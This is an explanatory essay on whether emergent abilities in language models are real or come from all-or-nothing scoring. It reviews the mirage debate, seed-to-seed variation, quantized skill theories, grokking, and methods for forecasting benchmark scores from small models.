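GPT-3's loss on addition must have fallen much faster than its loss on general text. If we treat all the questions as equally hard, scores of 8% and 80% correspond to total losses of 2.5 and 0.22 nats per answer, an elevenfold reduction from about 13 times the computing power. Under the Chinchilla law, the same increase in computing power would reduce the removable loss on general text by only about a third. A power law through the two addition losses gives a score of about 0.5% at 6 billion parameters, consistent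 with the reported figure of less than 1%.

GPT-3's addition scores are therefore compatible with smooth improvement, but only if addition improved far faster than general text prediction. All-or-nothing scoring can explain why the smaller models seemed unable to add, but not why the larger ones learned addition so quickly. A forecaster who had only the loss on general text would still have missed that rapid improvement.

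### The most probable option

Most multiple-choice tests produce all-or-nothing scores in another way. The model gets one point if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. Suppose successive models give the correct option on a two-option question probabilities of 0.40, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60. Their scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the score changes only at the smallest increase in probability, from 0.49 to 0.51.

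The all-or-nothing rule works like the pass mark in Zhao's example. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares the rule to a one-metre hurdle. An athlete whose jumps gradually get higher will suddenly start to clear it.

A continuous metric such as the Brier score has no threshold to cross. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. The four models in the example score 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16.

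A benchmark's average score jumps only if models start answering many of its questions correctly at about the same model size. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, models will start getting them right at different sizes, and the average will rise gradually. A sharp rise in a multiple-choice score therefore suggests that the questions have something in common, such as a skill they all require.

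Loss and the Brier score also depend on confidence, so they can improve when the model is no better at choosing the correct option. A small model that always gives one of two options a probability of 0.99 but is right only half of the time has an average loss of about 3.3 bits and a Brier score of 0.49. A larger model that gives both options a probability of 0.5 improves these to 1 bit and 0.25, although its choices would also be no better than chance.

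Wei and colleagues found something like this in three BIG-Bench tasks. As LaMDA grew, the average log probabilities of the correct and incorrect options rose together, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. Accuracy increased substantially only once the two averages separated. Some of the steady improvement in loss before the jump was therefore probably not progress towards choosing the right answer.

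### Too few questions to see a small success rate

A small test can make a low success rate look like zero. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, and a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting none right. Testers would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success, and about 100,000 to measure the rate to within about a tenth of its value, because that takes roughly 100 successes.

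In the table of ten-token answers, the smallest model has exactly this success rate. The next model is 28 times as likely to be right, but on 100 questions the two models would probably get zero and about three right. Those scores look like noise around zero, and a forecaster could not recover the trend from them. Testers can also ask for many answers to each question, as pass@k does.

Small improvements are also hard to detect on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions. If each had two options, a model that guessed would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Several successive models could each be a few points better than guessing without anyone noticing.

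Exact match makes the shortage of questions worse, because a model with a moderate chance of getting each token right has only a tiny chance of getting the whole answer right. A hundred ten-token answers contain a thousand tokens, which is enough to distinguish a model that gets half the tokens right from one that gets 70% right.

Large gaps between model sizes also make steady improvement look sudden. PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. One commenter blamed such gaps for the surprise at GPT-3's arithmetic. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post replying to critics, Wei accepts that accuracy would probably look continuous if developers trained models of every size in between. But he argues that scores would still be flat up to some size, and that extrapolating the flat part would not predict the rise.

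### Changing the metric while keeping the answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples in the prompt. Performance on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size when the researchers scored them by exact match, but improved gradually when they scored the same answers by token edit distance.

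They also generated more test questions. With the larger test, even the smallest models were right more often than chance, and exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is the stronger part of the experiment because it reveals a trend in the same metric that had seemed to jump. But the trend is coarse, with only four models. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, which has 6.7 billion, and the data cannot show how smooth the curve is between them.

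The researchers could not query most of the other models with reported jumps, so they analysed published BIG-Bench results. They used an emergence score, which divides the difference between the highest and lowest results by the typical difference between neighbouring models. The typical difference is the square root of the median squared difference, and the score is negative if the best result comes before the worst. Five models with results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 have an emergence score of 4, while five with results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 have an emergence score of 40.

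At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, only four metrics showed emergence, and two of them, exact match and the most-probable-option rule, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each metric. If 90% of its tasks used those two metrics, they would account for about 90% of the cases even if scoring had no effect.

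Rescoring individual tasks avoids this problem. LaMDA's outputs were available, so the researchers rescored the multiple-choice tasks on which it showed jumps using the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This does not prove that LaMDA was gradually getting better at choosing the correct option, because the Brier score also improves when a model becomes less overconfident.

Some reported jumps could also be flukes. With 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, there are nearly 90,000 combinations to search for jumps. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the total at about a million.) Most tasks use only a few of the metrics, so the real number is smaller, but anyone who searches them all should expect to find some sharp curves by chance.

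In their last test, the researchers produced sudden jumps in the scores of image models, for which they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the share of photographs with an error below a chosen limit, the score rose abruptly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters also improved gradually when scored on single images, but seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when they got credit only for identifying every image in a group correctly.

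These image experiments prove that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump. They are weaker evidence about what causes the jumps in language models, because the researchers deliberately chose scoring rules that would produce jumps.

### Independent errors and greedy decoding

The formula p^L treats errors as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but say the approximation still produces curves of the right shape. They also use the same error rate for every token, although they know it varies.

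For a single question, the calculation does not require the tokens to be independent. Each token's probability is already conditioned on the preceding tokens, so a model that samples tokens from its probabilities writes the reference answer with probability e^(−total loss). The error comes from using one average value of p for many different questions.

In an invented test with ten-token answers, the model gives each correct token a probability p of 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.50 on the other half. It gets about 90% of the easy questions right and almost none of the hard ones, for a score of about 45%. But the average loss corresponds to p = 0.70, which would imply a score of only about 3% (0.70^10). When questions differ this much, the shape of the overall score curve depends mainly on how many questions become easy at each model size.

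GPT-3's results on longer sums also depart from the simple formula. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the largest model's accuracy was 100% on two-digit addition, 80.4% on three-digit, 25.5% on four-digit and 9.3% on five-digit. If each digit were an independent step with the same chance of success, that chance would be 93% for three-digit sums, 71% for four-digit sums and 62% for five-digit sums. The longer sums apparently had harder steps as well as more of them. A forecaster who applied the 93% from three-digit sums to five-digit sums would have predicted about 70% accuracy, not 9.3%.

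Another assumption is that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Only then is p the chance that it writes the correct token. Greedy decoding, which is common in tests, always picks the most probable token. If the correct token has a probability of 0.28, greedy decoding always fails when another token has 0.30 and always succeeds when no other token exceeds 0.20, even though the loss on the correct token is the same in both cases.

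To cover greedy decoding, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, used the rank of the correct token instead of its probability. They define R_k as the share of tokens in a text for which the correct token is among the model's k most probable ones. R_1 is therefore the share that greedy decoding would get right if the preceding text were correct. They measured R_k for 24 models from four families on four datasets and found that

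−log R_k ∝ S^(−α)

where S is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. For values of k from 1 to about 100, this power law fits the data about as well as the usual scaling law fits loss. It breaks down when k approaches the size of the vocabulary, since the correct token is then almost always included whatever the model's size.

If positions are independent, greedy decoding gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability R_1^L. The earlier argument then applies with R_1 in place of p, so a smooth trend in ranks can produce a late rise in exact match. For k > 1, R_k^L is the chance that every correct token is among the top k candidates, which is higher than the chance that the model picks them all.

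Yue and colleagues conclude that emergence is a predictable effect of a smooth law, and that longer answers make it sharper. Their formula does not support the second claim if the horizontal axis is model size, because a longer answer then only moves the curve to larger models, as with loss. Their exponent for k = 1 is below 0.1. Even an exponent of 0.1 would let the exact-match score rise by at most about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, whereas GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose by 72 points over a slightly larger range. The rank-based account extends the argument to greedy decoding, but it still works only if the model improves much faster on the task than on general text.

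### Explaining a jump and predicting it

In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer accepts that artificial general intelligence could have huge consequences but concludes from the work that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." The paper makes a more cautious claim, that previously reported emergent abilities are likely to be a mirage but language models may still have others.

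Wei objects that finding a smooth metric after a jump is different from using it to predict the jump. He says such a metric would be very valuable if it could forecast exact match, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His team had measured small models' loss as it improved and still could not tell from it when their scores would rise. He contrasts this with GPT-4, whose loss on some tests was predictable from models with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

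Such a forecast is difficult even when the smooth trend is real, because under the formula a small uncertainty in the smooth metric becomes a large one in the score that people care about. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to have p = 0.90, give or take 0.03. For ten-token answers, the expected score is 35%, with a range from 25% to 48%. For hundred-token answers, an error of only 0.003 around p = 0.99 gives a range from 27% to 50%.

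Many tasks also have no obvious length L. An addition has a known number of digits, but a mathematical proof or a repair to a large program may take any number of steps, and failing at one step can ruin the rest. As Windows on Theory points out, people often can't break such a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. A forecast of the next model's loss may therefore not show which new tasks the model will solve, an objection Gwern had raised in the debate over GPT-3.

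Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) add that the abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of individual token probabilities. They note that abrupt thresholds are common in mathematics. In a random network, for example, large groups of points that are all connected to one another appear suddenly as the number of connections grows.

### What is partial credit worth?

Wei also argues that exact match is the right goal for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is wrong, even if it is closer than −2.591, and he considers any rule for giving it partial credit arbitrary.

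Token edit distance is a somewhat arbitrary measure of closeness. If every digit is a token, 37 and 98 are both one replacement away from 38, although 37 is off by 1 and 98 is off by 60. If the correct answer is 100, 99 is three edits away and 900 is only one. Scoring the same answers by a different rule, such as the size of the numerical error, could give a differently shaped curve.

This objection matters less if partial credit is meant to detect progress before the model is usable. A model that gets nine digits out of ten right is useless as a calculator, but its developers would like to know that it is close. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the task and the metric as separate choices. A developer could track edit distance for early warning and exact match to decide when the model is ready for use.

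The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that changing the metric would not change the fact that a model has acquired an ability. That is true of the largest GPT-3 model, which can add three-digit numbers on any reasonable metric. But saying when the ability appeared requires a standard for having it. In the table of ten-token answers, success rises from 0.1% to 90%, and nothing in the models determines which success rate counts as having the ability. A user might require 99% reliability, while someone worried about a dangerous ability might care about a 1% success rate.

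Before the mirage paper appeared, Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers using every metric the benchmark provided, including ones that give partial credit. All three tasks still showed jumps. However, partial credit does not guarantee a gradual curve. BLEU, one of the metrics, counts matching runs of up to four words. If each word is right with probability p, a run of four is right with probability p^4, which rises from 6% at p = 0.5 to 66% at p = 0.9. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that ROUGE, another of the metrics, also changes sharply when the error rate changes slightly.

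Some of Wei's other examples are harder to attribute to scoring. On certain tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then improves sharply. A steady rise in p cannot produce this pattern, because p^L always increases with p. On the task of converting text from the phonetic alphabet, LaMDA's loss improved only slowly among the smaller models, then bent sharply at about the same model size as the score. All-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced that bend, because loss has no threshold and does not require ten correct tokens in a row. The bend could still be partly due to luck, since there was only one training run at each size. Researchers can test this by training the same model from many random seeds.

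## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics, and averages that hide them

A random seed is a number that fixes a neural network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees its training data, so two runs with different seeds produce different models. Developers of large models usually train only one of each size, and a graph of their results cannot separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size. On several tasks, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and the split remained under continuous metrics.

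### Two hundred runs at every size

The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. The researchers trained 200 addition models and 250 counting models at each model size. At many sizes, accuracy on the longer problems was either high or low, with few models in between.

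When some training runs learn an ability and others don't, the ability can seem to appear suddenly even if the chance of learning it rises gradually with model size. For example, failing runs might score 5% and successful runs 85%, with larger models more likely to succeed.

| Relative model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 5% |
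| 4 | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| 8 | 60% | 53% | 85% |
| 16 | 75% | 65% | 85% |
| 32 | 90% | 77% | 85% |

The average rises steadily, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 85%. A developer who trains one model of each size sees each model score either 5% or 85%. About 46% of such developers would see a single clean jump, though not always at the same size. Nearly all the others would see the ability appear and then disappear in a larger model.

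Zhao and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they tested models on addition. The most common accuracy across runs jumped at a certain model size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared. The researchers interpret this as the minimum capacity that the task requires. Most runs began to succeed only in larger models, so a graph with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

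On the counting task, average accuracy fell as the networks became wider and then recovered. The successful runs kept improving with width, and the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success. This might explain some of the cases Wei raised against the mirage argument, since in those cases performance gets worse over several model sizes before it improves.

Exact match could have created the two groups, since one wrong digit makes a 40-digit sum wrong. The researchers therefore tried a continuous metric. For each answer, they took the largest loss on any single token, and they averaged these losses over all answers. The addition runs still formed two groups. In the counting runs, the failing group was more spread out but still visible.

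The choice of continuous metric still affects how wide the gap looks. The researchers used the largest token loss in each answer because errors are rare within an answer, and averaging over all tokens would have hidden the failures. The experiment shows that scoring thresholds did not cause the split, but it gives no natural unit for measuring the distance between the groups.

Variation between training runs also changes what a forecaster needs to estimate. If 5% of runs succeed at a given model size, a developer who trains one model will probably conclude that models of that size cannot learn the task. Even 20 runs give only a 64% chance of at least one success.

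### The split in language models

Hundreds of full training runs of a large language model would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with about half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different random replacements for each mixture.

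When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with the 10% mixture.

The groups also appeared in the loss. The researchers applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest difference between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. For the 10% mixture, the p-value was below 0.001, so a single-peaked distribution would very rarely produce a difference this large. By contrast, the copies' loss on their training text formed one smooth peak. Luck had a large effect on how the copies did on MMLU but little effect on how well they predicted text in general.

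But this is weak evidence that knowledge arrives suddenly. A copy that scores close to 0% does far worse than guessing, usually because it fails to name an option. The two groups differ mainly in whether the copies had relearned the answer format, which Schaeffer and Koyejo treat as separate from choosing the right answer. The 80 copies also started with the same parameters outside the replaced layers. They were recovering an ability that the original model had, so 80 models trained from scratch might not split the same way.

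Another experiment avoids these problems, though with much smaller models. The researchers trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Two rules fitted the training examples. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main auxiliary verb. For a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives a grammatical question. With three layers, the runs' scores on such sentences clustered around 70%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the two groups had apparently learned different rules. The distribution of loss across runs again had more than one peak.

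### Thresholds in loss and claims of phase transitions

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reported sudden changes under continuous metrics in 2024, when it plotted task scores against loss. On eight of its 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K.

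The researchers rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model scores by giving each of the four options a probability of 1/4 (the squared errors sum to (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75). The models were therefore still doing no better than guessing, and the early improvement probably meant only that they were becoming less overconfident.

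These curves bend at a threshold and then climb gradually, so they contain no jump. The cause of the bend is unclear. The researchers used continuous metrics only on the two exam benchmarks, where learning to answer by letter could produce a bend. They scored the two mathematics benchmarks by exact match, which can delay the visible rise on its own. The value of 2.2 also applies only to models with the same tokenizer and training text.

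Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make a stronger claim, though their experiment is weaker. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds. Between about steps 230 and 250, several statistics of the generated text changed together, while nothing unusual happened to the loss. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

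Hong and Hong argue that the change is not an effect of scoring, because their metrics are continuous and several agree. But they count a word as correct only if it appears in the training text, so "you" requires three correct characters in a row. Steady gains in character accuracy could therefore produce a late rise in correct words, much as they do under exact match. The statistics all come from the same generated words, so their agreement adds little evidence. Physicists identify a phase transition partly by how it sharpens as the system grows, but Hong and Hong tested only one model size. They found a fast change in spelling, but their experiment gives little reason to call it a phase transition.

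### What changes inside the model

In a transformer, attention heads determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tied sudden gains in ability to changes in these heads. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and saved copies from many points in training.

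In one task, each model saw the digits 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to predict the final 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied with the random seed. In a typical run, the probability of the correct digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

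To find the cause, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that could do the task with the one just before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint with the later one's attention patterns in up to 16 heads, without changing its parameters. This recovered most of the gain. One of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to find the token to copy, and the model needed both. They found similar sudden changes in three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

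To study why such patterns are hard to learn, they used an artificial task in which the right pattern is known. The model received 16 random bits, and each bit it had to predict depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and a model that has found only two of the right three still does no better than guessing. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the model found the right bits for another output. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

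The intervention on Pythia is better evidence of a real internal change than the shape of any curve, but it does not rule out gradual progress beforehand. The researchers tracked the probability of the correct token, and a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is barely visible on a linear axis even though it cuts the loss by 6.6 bits. The abilities were also elementary, and the researchers leave open whether the findings extend to harder abilities or to models with more than a billion parameters.

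They mostly tested each ability with a single prompt because the timing of the jump varied even between prompts for the same task. An average over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the result on any one of them.

### Many small jumps make a smooth loss

The same averaging may explain how the loss of a language model can fall smoothly while individual abilities arrive suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. At any moment, a network has either learned a given skill or not. They number the skills from the most often needed to the least, and assume that the k-th skill helps with a fraction p_k of tokens, where

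p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

and α is a positive constant. On tokens that need a skill, the average loss is b before the network learns it and a afterwards. If the network learns the skills in order, then after n skills the loss is still b on all tokens that need a later one. The share of such tokens is the sum of p_k over all k greater than n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). The average loss is therefore

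L_n ≈ a + c(b − a)n^(−α)

where c is a constant that depends only on α. The loss follows a power law in the number of skills, although the network learns each skill in a single step. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and we get a scaling law for size with exponent α.

The steps in the average loss are too small to notice. With α = 1, the hundredth skill helps with about 0.006% of tokens. If learning it saves 5 bits on each of them, the average loss falls by 0.0003 bits. A user who relies on that skill would still see a sudden change.

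The model also predicts how loss depends on training data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, rarer skills need more data, and the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/(α+1)) with D training examples. The exponent for data is then α/(α+1), smaller than the exponent for model size.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, each of which asked whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. They made the subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. The average loss of small networks fell roughly as the formulas predict, while the loss on each subtask dropped sharply at its own network size or point in training. Because the researchers built the dataset to fit their assumptions, the result shows only that the mechanism can work.

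Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured the smoothing directly in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained a network on 64 tasks of this kind, and the fall in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall on the median task. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. Frequency does not fully determine the order, so their theory divides a skill's frequency by its difficulty for a network that already has certain other skills. For example, squaring a number three times gives its eighth power, so a network that can already square has an easier route to x⁸.

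### Does language consist of separate skills?

The evidence from real language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. For the first six models, average loss fell as a power law of model size with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh and largest did not fit the trend. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that needs a single skill, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes.

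The researchers explain this by proposing that most tokens benefit from several skills, which a network learns at different sizes. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a sharp drop can be attributed to one skill and a gradual decline to many, so almost any curve fits. A more demanding test would identify the skills independently and then check when a model learns them. Michaud and colleagues took a first step by grouping tokens by how each would change the model's parameters in training. They tentatively found that the group sizes roughly followed a power law with the expected exponent.

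*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory also tends to underestimate the exponent for training steps, although it predicts the one for model size well. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, the network learns skills one after another, and each takes the same amount of time. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to the number of training steps, so the two exponents are equal, which is closer to published results. Both theories assume separate skills and produce a smooth average.

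Researchers still use the idea to derive practical formulas. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. Model size and text both limit the number of skills learned, so adding more of one helps little when the other is scarce. Such a formula can fit the loss without predicting which skills the next model will have.

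### Total output and other aggregates

Some participants in the debate over Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts made a similar argument about total economic output. Suppose an economy has 1,000 equal industries, and each year 30 of them double their output overnight, on different dates. Total output grows by 3% in the first year, in 30 steps of 0.1%. Nobody could tell from the total that each industry's growth happened overnight.

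Averaging hides jumps only if each is small and they come at different times. If a single invention doubled the output of 300 of those industries on the same day, total output would rise by 30% at once. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI's usefulness depends on many separate abilities or on a few that many tasks share. Minniti and colleagues built a simple example of shared abilities by training a network on 32 tasks, each of which required one skill of its own and one shared with other tasks. On one task, the network first learned the task's own skill, and the loss stalled at about half a bit. It fell again only after the network learned the shared skill. If many tasks require only that same remaining skill, the network can complete them all together once it learns it.

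Loss fell smoothly in past language models, which suggests that no single step in training or scale added a skill that mattered for a large share of tokens. This is weak evidence about skills that are rare in text but valuable in use, because bits per character weights each skill by how often it helps predict text rather than by what people will pay for it.

### Hidden progress in grokking

A sudden rise in a score can also hide gradual change inside a single network. In grokking, a network trained repeatedly on the same examples soon memorises them but fails on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumps.

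Suppose two mechanisms in the network determine its answer. On new examples, the memorising mechanism adds 5 points to the score of a wrong answer, while a general rule adds to the score of the right one an amount that grows steadily from 0 to 10. Accuracy stays at zero until the general rule's contribution passes 5 points, then jumps to 100%. Someone who could measure the rule separately would see progress from the start.

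Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did something like this for a small network that had learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face. They worked out the trained network's algorithm and used it to define continuous measures of how far the algorithm had developed. These measures improved before accuracy on new examples jumped. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar build-up in networks that see each training example only once. Useful internal features form gradually while performance is still poor, and then the network suddenly learns to do the whole task.

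Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only because they had already worked out how a trained network solved the task. Before the first success, nobody would know which of the many quantities inside a network to track. Wei's objection to smooth metrics found after a jump therefore applies here too. The measures could be more useful when a developer trains another network on the same task and expects it to learn the same algorithm.

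### Emergence without a jump

Researchers who study complex systems use "emergence" to mean something other than a steep curve. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, require at minimum that a system has organised itself so that a much shorter description can predict its behaviour. Their standard example is a fluid, whose flow physicists can predict from properties such as pressure and total mass without following individual molecules. This holds even if the fluid never changes abruptly.

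They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone calls a property emergent:

- Adding more components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition, into an organisation that needs a new description.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work better.
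- It finds a small set of building blocks from which it can represent many different things.
- What it learns on one task lets it succeed on others.

A jump in performance can be evidence for the second condition only if it comes with such a reorganisation. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only when every part is in place. Adding the last control loop takes its performance from zero to full, yet nobody would call the result emergent. They also note that training adjusts every parameter of a language model towards predicting text, whereas nobody adjusts the molecules of a fluid to make it flow. Extensive training might have built in each of the model's abilities piece by piece, so impressive behaviour is weak evidence of emergence.

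A graph of scores cannot establish emergence under this definition, whatever metric it uses. The attention patterns in Pythia come closer to establishing it, since a few heads account for most of a sudden gain, but they explain only a handful of simple tasks. To show emergence in the addition models, researchers would have to look inside the successful runs and find a compact procedure that predicts the models' answers, including their mistakes, better than a list of memorised patterns does.

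## Predicting task scores from smooth measures

In the 2021 argument over GPT-3, critics of smooth metrics wanted to know in advance which abilities the next model would have. Developers have since worked on a narrower version of that problem, in which they train a series of small models and try to forecast a much larger model's score on a chosen benchmark. Most of their methods replace bits per character on general text with a smooth measure of performance on that benchmark.

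### From compute to loss to accuracy

The most common method has two steps. Meta used it for its Llama 3 models, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. First, the developer measures the small models' loss on the correct answers and fits a scaling law that predicts this loss from training compute. Second, the developer fits an S-curve that converts the loss into accuracy:

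B = E + A·C^(−α)

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B − m)))

Here C is compute, B is the number of bits the model needs per byte of the correct answer, and E is the lowest value B can reach. The constant m is the value of B at which the model gets half the questions right, and s sets the steepness of the S-curve. On a multiple-choice test, the curve starts from the score for guessing instead of zero.

In an invented example, E is 0.3, the smallest model needs 1.00 bits per byte, and every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the gap to E. The last three columns show the accuracy under three different S-curves.

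| Relative compute | Bits per byte | m = 0.45, s = 20 | m = 0.60, s = 20 | m = 0.75, s = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0% | 5% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 2% | 24% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 6% | 57% | 100% |

Suppose the developer has trained several models, but none with more compute than the second row. The first step still works because the loss is already falling, so the developer can fit a curve to it. The second step fails because all three S-curves match the small models' near-zero scores, yet their forecasts for the largest model range from 6% to 100%. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that even with better data, the result of the second fit is sensitive to the fitting program's starting values.

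This happened with Delphi, a series of open models the Marin team built to study scaling. The smallest took 3 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOPs, the usual unit of training compute) and the largest took 10²³. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team publicly registered a forecast of the largest model's loss and came within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the final run. But when van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted both steps to the smaller Delphi models in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, they forecast a score of almost zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest model solved about a quarter of them. The forecast was off by 16 to 24 percentage points, depending on how many small models they used.

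Marin had avoided this by fitting the S-curve to 11 outside models that could already solve some of the problems. With these models, the second step worked well, but errors in the first step mattered more. In the table's middle curve, an error of 0.02 bits per byte near the halfway point changes the forecast by about 10 percentage points. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that forecasts for Delphi could still be poor with the outside models included, because the largest model was close to the steepest part of the curve. A developer training the world's most capable model would also have no stronger models to use.

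The usual error bars may understate the uncertainty in the first step. In a simulation that imitated the Pythia models, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that intervals meant to contain the true losses 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time beyond the range of the fitted models.

### GPT-4 and the average of logarithms

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast that skipped the intermediate loss. OpenAI wanted to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. For each problem, it estimated the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that work. It then fitted a power law to the average logarithm of these rates:

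−average of log(pass rate) = a·C^(−b)

Taking logarithms before averaging changes which problems affect the average most. The table shows an invented test with two problems. The geometric mean in the last column is the exponential of the average logarithm.

| Model | Easy problem | Hard problem | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0.01% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Medium | 60% | 0.1% | 30% | 2.4% |
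| Large | 70% | 1% | 36% | 8.4% |

The ordinary average mostly reflects the easy problem, while the geometric mean mostly reflects the hard one and grows roughly 3.5-fold at each step. The logarithms therefore show steady progress on a problem that even the large model almost never solves.

This also explains why OpenAI had to use only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a model never solves makes that model's average infinite. Substituting a small number for zero would not help much, because the result would depend on the number chosen. In the table, changing the small model's rate on the hard problem from 0.01% to 0.0001% would lower the geometric mean tenfold.

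The GPT-4 Technical Report set aside the 15 hardest HumanEval problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

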